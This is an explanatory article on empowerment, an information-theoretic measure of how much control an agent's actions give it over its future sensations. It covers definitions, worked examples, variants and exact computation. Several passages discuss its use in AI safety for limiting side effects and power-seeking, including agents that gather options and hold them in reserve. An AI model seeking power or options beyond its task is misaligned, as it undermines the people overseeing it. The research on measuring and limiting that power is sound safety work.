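# Empowerment: measuring an agent's control as the information its actions can send to its future

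## Actions, sensors and the information between them

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent has over what it will later sense. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a bacterium, a robot or a program that browses the web. Empowerment is the most information, measured in bits, that the agent's actions could carry into its later sensations. It doesn't depend on the agent's goals, so it is high whenever the agent can reach many futures that it can tell apart, even if it wants none of them. It is zero if the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive.

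Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the idea at the University of Hertfordshire in *Empowerment* (2005). They proposed that seeking empowerment could guide living things and robots when no particular task does. About ten years later, AI safety researchers became interested in keeping empowerment low, because limiting how much an agent could influence might keep its effects small.

### The perception-action loop

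A woman in a locked room sees that it is dark, flips the switch for the lamp, and sees that the room is lit. In *Empowerment — An Introduction*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe cycles like this with four variables: the state of the environment (R), what the agent's sensors register (S), the action it takes (A) and, if it has one, its memory (M).

At any moment the world is in some state R, and the woman's senses pick up part of it. She can see whether the lamp is on, but not what is behind the door. She then chooses an action based on what she senses and perhaps remembers. The next state of the world depends on its present state and her action, her next sensation depends on that new state, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this the perception-action loop. Her action affects what she sees only through the wiring, the bulb and the air, and anything that interferes along the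 way weakens her control over what she sees.

Klyubin and his co-authors treated the part of the perception-action loop that runs from action to later sensation as a communication channel, like a telephone line. When a person sets a switch, the position she chooses is the message, and what she sees a second later is the received signal. Unlike in an ordinary telephone call, the sender and receiver are the same person.

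A person locked in a small room may never use a key she is given, but with it she could unlock the door and see the corridor outside. The example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of open research problems, in which an agent locked in a small room has low empowerment and the same agent with a key has more, because within a few steps it could get out and affect the world outside. Most people would agree that the key gives her more control, but measuring how much more requires some information theory.

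### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain one is about something before finding out. For a variable Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits, and an outcome that is already certain has 0 bits. For a given number of possible values, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

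Usually one knows something that bears on Y. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once one knows another variable X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x)

Subtract the remaining uncertainty from the original uncertainty and the difference is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing X tells about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Let X be the position the woman chooses for the switch, and Y what she then sees, light or dark. Suppose the switch always works. Its position then determines what she sees, so H(Y|X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(Y). If she chooses "on" and "off" equally often, that is 1 bit. If she likes the light and chooses "on" nine times in ten, the mutual information falls to 0.47 bits, even though the switch works just as well.

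Channel capacity takes the habit out. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can produce:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions p(x)

For the switch that always works, mutual information is highest when the woman uses both positions equally often, and the capacity is 1 bit however she actually uses it. Capacity depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on how someone uses it. Empowerment is a capacity, so it describes what an agent could do without predicting what it will do.

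Now let the wiring be bad, so that one time in ten the lamp ends up in the opposite state to the one she chose. Equal use is still best, and it still makes light and dark equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. This time, though, knowing the switch position leaves a 10% doubt about the lamp. That doubt amounts to

H(0.1) = 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

and the capacity is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, works through the same channel as a noisy disk drive that flips a tenth of the bits written to it.

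A switch that works 90% of the time gives her less than 0.9 bits of control, because the lamp can match her choice by luck. If the lamp ignored her and came on at random, it would still match her choice half the time, but the formula gives zero bits because she has no control over it. The formula gives a full bit for a switch that *always* does the opposite of its label. This seems right too, since anyone who knows about the fault can set the light as they want it.

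Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that a noisy channel's capacity, here 0.53 bits per use, is the highest rate at which messages can get through with as few errors as one likes, if the sender encodes them in long enough blocks. In MacKay's illustration, two of the noisy drives can store as much as one nearly perfect drive, because this requires only half a reliable bit per stored bit, which is less than 0.53. Similarly, the woman at the switch could use a long run of unreliable flips to send a little over half as many reliable bits.

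We can now calculate how much the key adds to her capacity. If she has a minute, a working switch and no key, she can bring about two situations that she can tell apart, a lit room and a dark one, so her capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the key she can bring about a third, standing in the corridor with the door shut behind her. When every action has a certain outcome, she can send the most information by spreading her choices evenly over the distinguishable outcomes, and the capacity is the logarithm of their number. With the key, that is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If she had an hour, the key would add far more, since the corridor leads to other places.

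Mutual information can't measure control by itself because it is symmetric. X carries exactly as much information about Y as Y does about X, and the quantity doesn't show which causes the other. If a man draws his curtains every evening when it gets dark, his curtains carry a good deal of information about whether it is dark outside, but he has no control over the sun. If he tossed a coin to decide when to draw them, the connection would vanish. Capacity, as researchers use it for empowerment, requires the input to be chosen freely in this way. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes this as removing whatever normally controls the agent and studying the "empty shell" that is left, with a random source choosing the actions. The randomness can reach the sensors only through the actions, so any trace of it that later appears there must be an effect of the actions.

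### Where the idea came from

The Hertfordshire group began by criticizing utility functions, the formulas that assign a value to each situation so that an adaptive system can choose among them. Someone has to design and tune a new one for each system and task. Fitness functions, which do the same job in simulated evolution, have the same drawback. The group looked to nature and found a partial answer in homeostasis, the way organisms keep body temperature or sugar levels steady. The mechanism is general, but what it keeps steady is specific to each branch of life.

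Evolution also seemed to them a slow way to learn. A single wrong move can kill an animal, and deaths give a small population only sparse feedback to learn from. So they conjectured that there might be a utility that takes the same form for every creature, depends only on the creature's immediate situation, and would guide it long before natural selection did.

Their examples of what such a utility would have to cover were the concentration of sugar around a bacterium, the rank of a chimpanzee in its group and the money in a person's bank account. These different quantities all give an agent more options. More sugar lets the bacterium live longer and so reach more places, higher rank gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and more money lets the person do more things. They found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where players improved a great deal once they grasped that,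 other things being equal, it is better to have more "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

Mobility is almost the same measure as empowerment, but counting moves fails outside board games because different actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of an agent with a hundred actions and only one perceived result. That agent has no control over the world, while an agent that can reliably bring about two results it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. Channel capacity accounts for both problems, since duplicate actions don't increase it and unreliable actions add less to it.

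The group counted only results that the agent itself can perceive. This followed the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals see the world in terms of what they can perceive and do there. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire at will, but if the patient never perceives any effect of it, then by this definition he has no control there. Because only perceived results count, anyone can calculate the measure from the agent's sensors, its actions and the link between them, without deciding what any of it is for. The group summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

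The biological claims are open to question. The sugar example has to link food to survival and survival to choice, and with enough such steps almost anything useful could count as an option. Salge and colleagues, one of whom helped invent empowerment, concede that neither their survey nor the work it covers is a conclusive argument for the hypotheses behind it. They also point out that an agent that seeks only empowerment will pass over a goal someone else cares about if reaching it leaves the agent with few options. None of this affects the mathematics, because a measure of options can be sound even if no bacterium has ever behaved as though it were using one.

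### Why safety researchers took an interest

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* introduces empowerment through the problem of side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every disruption in advance. The following year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, included one for this problem. The aim was to give agents a general heuristic against side effects, so that designers would not have to specify each constraint.

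One suggestion in the 2016 survey was to discourage the agent from getting into positions where it *could* easily do damage. For example, a cleaning robot should not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it doesn't intend to use the water there. Empowerment was the best-known measure of this potential influence. The intuition, in the words of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that "when an agent has greater control, side effects tend to be larger."

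The argument about vases concerns harms, but it also applies to resources. A company that wants to stop an AI agent from gaining more power than its job requires could list resources, such as money, computing time, passwords and software tools, and limit each one. Such limits are easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but they don't cover anything left off the list. A rule that the woman in the locked room may not have a key still allows her a lockpick, a phone, or a friend in the corridor who would open the door if she knocked. Each of these would raise her capacity for the same reason a key would. If sugar, rank and money are all ways of having options, as the Hertfordshire group argued, then a single measure of options might replace the whole list and also cover the items nobody thought of.

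Interest in a measure without goals has grown again with agents built on language models. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* that tests of such agents check a few goals that the testers picked, and so can miss an agent pursuing something outside them. They use empowerment to estimate an agent's capability and do not propose limiting the agent's empowerment. The appeal is still much the same, because nobody has to guess beforehand what the agent might pursue.

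The number can replace the list only if we can compute it. For the woman at the switch, this takes one line of arithmetic. But if an agent in a simple maze can move in four directions or stay put, it has 5ⁿ possible sequences of n actions, which is nearly ten million for ten steps. An agent that acts by writing sentences has far more.

Empowerment may also depend on how one describes the world. Klyubin and colleagues asked whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. It does if the description includes the feeling in the hands, but not if it includes only which page is showing. The friend in the corridor raises the woman's capacity only if the calculation includes the friend, so some of what was missing from the list of resources may instead be missing from the description. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* raises the objection that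 empowerment can also jump with the arbitrary choice of how far ahead to look.

A limit on empowerment would be meant to prevent harm, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* raised the concern that empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control things more than how much it can change them. The locked room shows why one might worry. If the woman has a box of matches instead of the key, she again has a third outcome to choose from, the room on fire. If that counts as a single outcome, her capacity is log₂ 3, the same 1.58 bits she had with the key.

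## The definition of empowerment and its variants

The woman at the switch acted once and looked once. Most agents act many times before the results that matter appear, so the definition has to cover sequences of actions. If the world starts in state r and the agent has n steps, its empowerment is

Eₙ(r) = max I(A;S | r), taken over all distributions p(a)

Here A is the sequence of n actions, treated as a single message, and a is one such sequence, such as "north, north, stay". S is the agent's sensor reading after the last action. The distribution p(a) assigns a probability to each possible sequence, and I(A;S | r) is the mutual information between the action sequence and the final sensor reading when the world starts in state r. The number of steps, n, is called the horizon.

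The maximization varies only p(a) and holds p(s|a,r) fixed. The latter is the probability that the sensors read s after the agent carries out sequence a from state r, which depends on the agent's body and surroundings.

### A grid with five actions

In a simple grid world, an agent can move one cell north, east, south or west at each step, or stay where it is. Its sensors register only which cell it is in. There are 5 × 5 = 25 possible two-step action sequences, but they lead to only 13 different cells: the starting cell, the four next to it, and eight that are two moves away.

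Each action sequence has one certain result, so H(S|A) is zero and empowerment is the maximum of H(S). As with the key in the locked room, this is the logarithm of the number of end states the agent can reach and tell apart. In the open the agent can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. Beside a long wall it can reach 9 cells, which gives 3.17 bits, and in a corner it can reach 6, for 2.58 bits.

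Now suppose that one time in five, after the agent's second move, a gust of wind drops it in one of the 13 cells at random. The agent ends up in its intended cell with probability 0.8 + 0.2/13, or about 0.82, and in each of the other 12 cells with probability 0.015. The final cell is now uncertain by 1.35 bits even when the action sequence is known, so empowerment falls to 3.70 − 1.35 = 2.35 bits, about the same as for an agent that can choose reliably among five cells. In the corner, with a gust that scatters the agent over the 6 cells there, empowerment falls from 2.58 bits to 1.55.

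*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) mapped empowerment in a noisy world where a taxi moves on a five-by-five grid. The driver can move, pick up a passenger or drop one off, and one move in five goes in a random direction. The calculation included no reward for delivering passengers. With a horizon of three steps, empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits and was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It was also higher close to a waiting passenger, and close to the destination once the passenger was on board, because the driver could then make a pick-up or drop-off that had no effect elsewhere.

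### One state, or an average over many

Each of these values is for a particular starting state r, and Salge and colleagues call it state-dependent empowerment. They average it over all possible world states, weighted by probability, to describe an agent that always knows which state it is in. An agent that doesn't know which state it is in has to be treated differently.

Suppose a woman has a locked box with a three-digit combination and time to try one code or leave the box alone. The only outcome that counts is whether the box ends up open. The combination is part of the state of the world, so in any given state one code is certain to open the box, and her state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. This is true for each of the thousand possible combinations, so the average is also 1 bit, even if she has no idea which code is right.

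Context-free empowerment reverses the order of the steps by averaging the probabilities p(s|a,r) over all the states before computing the capacity. After this averaging, any code she tries opens the box one time in a thousand, and the capacity is about 0.0005 bits. If she knows the first two digits, ten codes remain, and the capacity is about 0.05 bits. Salge and colleagues call such partial knowledge a context. Context-free empowerment is never more than the average empowerment over contexts, which is never more than the average over fully known states.

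An AI agent that lacks a password has the same state-dependent empowerment as it would if it knew the password, because the right keystrokes are among the sequences it could type. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, object to counting such options, since an option is of no use to an agent that can't learn how to take it. The higher number, which includes these options, is still useful to someone trying to limit the agent, because the agent may find the password later. Either number is defensible, but a statement of an agent's empowerment is incomplete unless it specifies what the agent is assumed to know.

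### Why the definition takes a maximum

Letting the agent choose among its sequences with equal probability would be easier than searching for the best p(a), and on the grid it makes little difference. Five of the 25 sequences end in the starting cell and only one ends two cells to the north, so the agent reaches some cells more often than others, and the mutual information is 3.54 bits instead of 3.70.

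The difference can be much larger. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses each action equally often, it reaches the second state one time in a hundred, and the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats, or 0.08 bits. (A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits.) The capacity is 1 bit, or about 0.69 nats. The agent attains it by taking the last action half the time and any of the others the rest of the time, since its actions lead to only two outcomes.

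A longer horizon can make the problem worse. Jung and colleagues also analyzed a world with three states and two actions, in which one state is a trap that the agent can't leave. From a state where the two actions have distinct results, choosing evenly between them gives the full 1 bit at one step. At five steps, most of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, and choosing evenly among them gives about 0.19 bits, while the capacity is still 1 bit.

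Agents that type commands are in a similar position. Nearly all strings of characters do nothing when entered as a command, but a very few delete a database. An agent that chose strings uniformly at random would have almost no influence, although it needs only one of those few to delete the database.

The distribution that attains the capacity does not predict what the agent will do. It gives the odd action a probability of one half, but the agent may never take that action, or may take no other. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) distinguishes the action an agent takes from the "probing" sequences in the calculation, which are never carried out. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes the same point about people that a robot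 is meant to assist, using the maximising behaviour only to score the person's state.

### Potential and effective empowerment

One can also measure how much information an agent's own behaviour sends. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation. An agent may have several policies, called skills, each labelled by a code Z. One skill might be "go to the north wall" and another "go to the door". If the agent picks a code at random and follows the matching skill, its effective empowerment is the mutual information between the code and the state it ends up in. Its potential empowerment is the capacity itself, the most mutual information that any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state.

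These names come from *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), which credits the distinction to Capdepuy's thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010). The 2026 paper also replaces the fixed horizon with a clock that stops at random, so that the measure doesn't depend on one arbitrary moment. If the clock has a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, the average wait is about ten steps, and near futures count for more than distant ones.

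An agent on the open grid that always walks two cells north has an effective empowerment of zero, because its final position gives no information about its choice. Its potential empowerment is still 3.70 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the mutual information a policy achieves never exceeds the state's empowerment. Observing an agent's behavior therefore gives only a lower bound on its potential empowerment.

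Belikov points out that empowerment in the original sense doesn't depend on the policy, so an agent can't raise the empowerment of a state by behaving differently in it. Researchers who say that an agent "maximises empowerment" may mean that it moves towards states with high capacity, or that it learns skills that use more of the capacity in its current state.

Seeking high potential empowerment and seeking high effective empowerment can lead to opposite behaviour. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that seeks high potential empowerment takes the robot to the top and keeps it there, since it can reach the most places from the top. Skills with high effective empowerment take it down, each by a different route. The robot at the top uses hardly any of its influence, but it is the one that would concern a safety researcher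 who worries about agents that gather options and hold them in reserve.

### Acting with and without feedback

In the n-step definition, the agent chooses all its actions at the start and carries them out without observing what happens. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent responds to what happens along the way. In the bad wiring example, suppose the woman has two steps. She presses "on" or "off", and one time in ten the lamp does the opposite. Then she can press again or leave the lamp as it is.

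If she has to decide both steps in advance, the second one doesn't help her, because a second press goes wrong as often as the first. Her capacity stays at 0.53 bits. If she can look at the lamp between steps, she presses again only when it is wrong. The lamp then ends up wrong only one time in a hundred, and her capacity rises to 1 − H(0.01) = 0.92 bits. In this case she chooses a skill, "get light" or "get dark", rather than a sequence of presses.

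Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most situations and would make the calculation much harder. Gregor and colleagues found in 2016 that it could make a large difference. They trained agents to reach as many distinct places as they could on grids where random pushes knocked them off course. Some agents could see where they were along the way, while others saw only the start and the end. In a 25-by-25 grid divided into four rooms, with 25 steps, the agents without feedback could reliably choose among the equivalent of 4.7 places, compared with 45.9 for those with feedback. In the smallest grid, six by six with six steps, the figures were 2.7 and 5.8. These figures show what the trained agents achieved, not exact capacities, but a tenfold gap is hard to attribute to training.

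Gregor and colleagues also built a grid to make open-loop calculation fail. Its cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and any other action sends the agent to a corner from which it seldom escapes. An agent that looks where it is can cross the dangerous area safely, but one that doesn't soon loses track of which colour it is on, because moves sometimes fail without warning. They computed the exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps and found that in this area it fell as the number of steps grew, so the agent appeared to have less control when it had more time to act.

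Gregor and colleagues argue that situations like the one in the grid are common in the real world. People drive through cities quite safely, but a driver who followed a plan made in advance, without looking, would almost certainly crash, so a driver's open-loop empowerment would be tiny. Underestimating an agent's control in this way is dangerous for anyone who wants to limit the agent.

### Final states and whole paths

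The standard definition counts only what the agent senses at the end. If the woman with the key goes out to the corridor, reads a letter there and comes back within the minute, she ends up in the same lit room as if she had never left. The trip adds nothing to her empowerment unless S includes her memory of it. Klyubin and colleagues allowed for this in 2005, noting that the whole series of sensor readings could be used instead of the last one.

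On the grid, the series of cells gives more information about the agent's actions than the last cell alone. Going north and then east is now distinct from going east and then north, and in the open each of the 25 action sequences has its own path. Two-step empowerment there rises from 3.70 bits to log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. In the corner there are 11 paths, so it rises from 2.58 bits to 3.46. The extra bits come from distinguishing detours like the trip to the corridor, and also from many differences in route that nobody would care about.

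Measuring empowerment over whole paths is harder for a closed-loop agent, because its actions also depend on what it senses. Some of the mutual information between its actions and its sensations may therefore not be control. For example, a man who draws his curtains when it gets dark does not control the darkness, even though the two are correlated.

The information theorist James Massey provided a way to separate the two directions in 1990, called directed information. For a series of actions and the sensation that follows each of them, it is

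I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i = 1 to n

At each step, the formula measures how much information the actions so far provide about the new sensation, beyond what earlier sensations provide. The man's curtains provide no information about tomorrow's sky beyond what today's sky provides, so the sum is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) restates a conservation law for this quantity, under which the mutual information between the two series equals the directed information from actions to sensations plus the directed information from sensations to actions. In the man's case, all of the mutual information comes from the second term.

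Capdepuy replaced mutual information with directed information in the definition of empowerment, and took the maximum over policies that can react. For the woman with two presses, the first step contributes 0.53 bits. At the second step she can leave the lamp as it is, which always works, or press for the opposite, which works nine times in ten. The capacity of that choice is 0.76 bits, so the total is 1.29 bits. This is more than the one bit that a single look at the lamp can convey, because it includes her influence on the lamp at both steps.

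Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this form because it gives the largest value. It is never smaller than open-loop empowerment or empowerment measured on final states alone, since the policies include every fixed action sequence and the path includes the final state.

Massey's directed information starts at the first time step and pairs every action with a sensation. Abel and colleagues generalised it to any two windows of time, so it can measure how much an agent's actions on Monday could affect what it observes on Friday. They also take the maximum over a chosen class of agents. Limiting the class to agents with a small memory, for example, gives the most influence that such an agent could have. They call the reverse flow plasticity, the extent to which observations can shape what the agent does. They prove that plasticity can conflict with empowerment, as an agent that responds more to its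 surroundings may have less room to influence them.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2013 introduction, returned to the question of feedback with a different closed-loop measure. Process empowerment is

max I(Sₙ ; A₁…Aₙ, S₁…Sₙ₋₁ | r), taken over all policies that can react

Process empowerment is the maximum information that the actions and the intermediate sensations can together provide about the final sensation. In a deterministic world, the actions determine the intermediate sensations, so process empowerment equals open-loop empowerment.

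One test compares open-loop and process empowerment for a robot at one end of a narrow bridge. There is water on both sides, a random wind pushes the robot off course, and the bridge leads to a wide open area. Open-loop empowerment dips in the middle of the bridge because many of the fixed action sequences end in the water, so a robot that always moves toward higher values stays on the near side. Process empowerment rises steadily across the bridge, so a robot that follows the same rule with this measure crosses. Over the whole map, both measures fall as the wind gets stronger, and the gap between them widens.

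Some of that gap may not be control. Suppose the woman presses "on" or "off" at random and then always leaves the lamp alone. After the first press, she can predict the lamp's final state exactly from what she sees, so process empowerment is a full bit, although nobody in her position can get the light they want more than 99 times in 100. Now replace her lamp with one that comes on or stays off at random at the first step and then keeps that setting whatever she presses. The table gives each measure for both lamps.

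| Measure | What the agent chooses | What has to be predicted, and from what | Bad wiring | Lamp that ignores her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | A fixed sequence | The final state, from the sequence | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Closed-loop, final state | A skill | The final state, from the skill | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| Closed-loop, directed information | A policy | Each new state, from the actions so far | 1.29 bits | 0 |
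| Process empowerment | A policy | The final state, from actions and earlier states | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the example of the lamp that ignores her, she has no control, but process empowerment is as high as it can be for a lamp. An agent could exceed a limit on this measure because it could observe the weather well.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the effects of both process noise and the agent's actions. They describe a purer version that would count only the effects of the actions, while still letting the agent react to what it observes. They kept the intermediate sensations in the measure because they had an algorithm for maximizing it in that form, and none ready for the purer version.

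## Exact computation and why it stops at small worlds

If an agent's actions always work, its empowerment can be found by counting the outcomes it can reach. Once actions can fail, the best way of choosing among them is no longer obvious and requires a search. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut independently published the same search method in 1972. It finds the capacity of any channel with finitely many inputs and outputs and is the standard way to calculate empowerment in small worlds.

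### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

The calculation starts from p(s|a), the probability of each outcome s after each action a, where a can be a whole sequence of actions. It also needs a first guess at the action distribution p(a), usually that all actions are equally likely. Each round has three steps.

1. Work out how often each outcome would occur if the agent chose its actions this way: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
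2. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from that overall mixture: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The score in the second step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. An action with unusual results gets a high score and so gains weight. The average score, weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current guess.

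Suppose the woman in the locked room has three buttons, two that turn the lamp on and one that turns it off. If she presses each a third of the time, she gets light two times in three. Each "on" button scores log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits, and the "off" button scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The average is 0.918 bits. In the third step, the weight of each "on" button goes from 1/3 to 1/3 × 1.5 = 1/2, and that of the "off" button goes from 1/3 to 1/3 × 3 = 1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Light and dark are now equally likely and every button scores 1 bit, so further rounds change nothing and the capacity is 1 bit.

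When every action has a certain result, one update from an even start is always enough. On the open grid, it takes the two-step value from 3.54 bits to the true 3.70. With noise it takes longer. Suppose the woman has a switch with two positions, one that always gives light and one that leaves the lamp on or off with equal probability. The best she can do is to use the unreliable position 40% of the time, which gives 0.322 bits. The algorithm approaches this value gradually:

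| Updates | Mutual information | Highest score of either position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.311 bits | 0.415 bits |
| 1 | 0.317 bits | 0.381 bits |
| 2 | 0.320 bits | 0.359 bits |
| 10 | 0.322 bits | 0.323 bits |

### A floor and a ceiling

The capacity always lies between the last two columns. It is at least the mutual information, because capacity is defined as the largest mutual information that any distribution over the woman's actions can give. It is also at most the highest score. If she used the best possible distribution, her mutual information would equal the average score of her actions, measured against the mixture of outcomes that this distribution produces. Against any other mixture, such as the one from an earlier guess, the average would be the same or larger, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. With the three buttons, the first round already shows that the capacity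 is between 0.918 and 1.585 bits.

Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, state that when the search is over, every action the agent uses has a score equal to the capacity and no unused action has a higher one. Pinto and Ribeiro (2026), in *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, use the same bounds to justify stopping when no input's probability grows by more than a chosen factor in an update. The factor they choose sets a guaranteed limit on the error in the computed capacity. Jung and colleagues instead stop when the estimate hardly changes between rounds, which is simple but doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the capacity.

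The guarantee covers only the capacity, not the action distribution. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (2022) proves that no general stopping rule can ensure that the current distribution is close to an optimal one. This matters little for empowerment, which is the capacity itself. In the three-button example, several distributions are equally good, since the woman could ignore one of the "on" buttons and do just as well.

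Showing that an agent's empowerment is below some level requires the upper bound, since the lower bound doesn't rule out higher values. The upper bound is valid only if the calculation scores every available action sequence, because an omitted sequence could have the highest score.

### Where the cost comes from

An agent with 17 possible actions has 17¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹², sequences of ten steps. In each round, the algorithm goes through every combination of a sequence and an outcome, which is about 10¹⁵ combinations in a world with 500 states. A computer that handled a billion combinations per second would need about twelve days for one round.

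The number of rounds is a much smaller problem. According to Fasoulakis and colleagues, a long-known bound says that the rounds needed for a given accuracy grow at most with the logarithm of the number of inputs. Doubling the horizon therefore squares the number of sequences but at most doubles this bound, so faster versions of the algorithm help only a little. In one small test, *Geometrical interpretation and improvements of the Blahut-Arimoto's algorithm* (2010) cut the number of rounds from 20 to 4, but each round still had to cover every input.

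Pinto and Ribeiro's work shows how far exact methods can go on current hardware. Their channel deletes some of the bits in its input string. Other researchers had handled strings of 17 bits in 2010, and Pinto and Ribeiro reached 31 bits, or about two billion possible inputs, on a single graphics card. Some of the calculations took up to a week, and for the hardest cases they had to loosen the tolerance from 0.005 bits to 0.05. In a maze with five actions, the same increase in input size would extend the horizon from seven steps to thirteen. They also had a simple rule for the channel's probabilities, and nobody has such a rule for a robot in a kitchen or an agent on the web.

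In a world without chance, one can mark the cells the agent can reach in one step, then the cells it can reach from those, and so on, instead of listing every sequence. On the open grid, nearly ten million ten-step sequences end in only 221 cells. With noise, two sequences aimed at the same cell may end up in different places when something goes wrong, so one can't simply merge them.

Allowing the agent to react to what it observes makes the list longer still. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 ten-step action sequences, but a policy has to specify an action for each of the 1,023 histories the agent might see, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an upper bound on empowerment for this case that needs no search. It is the number of steps times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, or 40.9 bits for ten steps and 17 actions.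 Because the bound depends only on these two numbers, it is the same even if the actions have no effect.

This calculation gives the empowerment of only one state, so mapping a world means repeating it for every state. The taxi world has only 25 cells but 500 states, because the passenger can be in five places and have four destinations. Adding ten light switches would multiply that by 1,024. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), which calculates open-loop empowerment state by state, uses a fixed subset of states when there are too many and reports the median. This keeps the work manageable, but the median can hide the state with the highest empowerment.

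Finally, exact computation requires the transition probabilities p(s|a) for every state. The designer of a grid world can write them down. For richer worlds, researchers can learn a model and simplify the calculation, or train a neural network to estimate empowerment, as in the survival game of *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026).

### Pruning the sequences

Many action sequences are redundant. In a grid where an agent can move in four directions but can't stay put, the 64 three-step sequences end in only 16 cells. Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment*, kept one sequence for each end cell, which loses no empowerment. They then kept even fewer sequences to look further ahead.

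Their method lists all sequences of a few steps, groups those with similar outcomes and keeps one from each group. It then extends each one by a few more steps and prunes again. With 16 sequences kept after every five steps, a 15-step search examines 33,792 sequences instead of 4¹⁵, or about a billion. The remaining sequences led far out in the four main directions and to many of the corners between them.

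When Anthony and colleagues kept only four of the 4,096 six-step sequences, they tended to be sequences that were the only way to reach their end cell. In a small world of four rooms, the four sequences didn't always go to different rooms. Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, explains that adding a 5% chance of a random move favoured sequences that ended far apart, because the agent was then less likely to carry out one sequence by accident while attempting another.

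The method does not preserve the numerical value of empowerment. Sixteen sequences can carry at most 4 bits, however long they are. In an open grid, an agent with four moves can reach 256 different cells in exactly 15 steps, so its true empowerment is 8 bits. Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that they stopped using empowerment to measure how desirable a state is and used it to pick out useful actions instead.

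For someone who wants to limit an agent, the omissions are more serious than the low estimate. After five steps, a sequence that ends beside a locked door may look no different from one that ends beside a wall. If the method drops the door sequence at that point, the calculation leaves out everything behind the door. The method therefore gives a lower bound on the agent's empowerment but no upper bound.

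### Sampling from a learned model

Jung and colleagues studied worlds whose state is continuous, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The sum in an action's score then becomes an integral, which usually has no exact solution. They estimated it by drawing random outcomes for each action sequence and averaging the logarithm over the samples.

Scoring a sample requires knowing how likely every other sequence was to produce it. The work in each round therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences, multiplied by the number of samples per sequence. With seventeen actions over ten steps, a round would need about 4 × 10²⁴ comparisons at one sample per sequence. Jung and colleagues typically looked three or five steps ahead in their experiments. Salge and colleagues noted that all the applications still had to run offline, which ruled the method out for robots that must compute empowerment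 while moving.

Jung and colleagues also worked without known transition probabilities. They recorded what happened when the agent tried actions and fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state along with a margin of error. To predict several steps ahead, they took the most likely next state, treated it as certain, and predicted again from there. This understates the uncertainty, so outcomes look easier to tell apart than they are and the empowerment estimate tends to be too high. They judged the error negligible over such short horizons.

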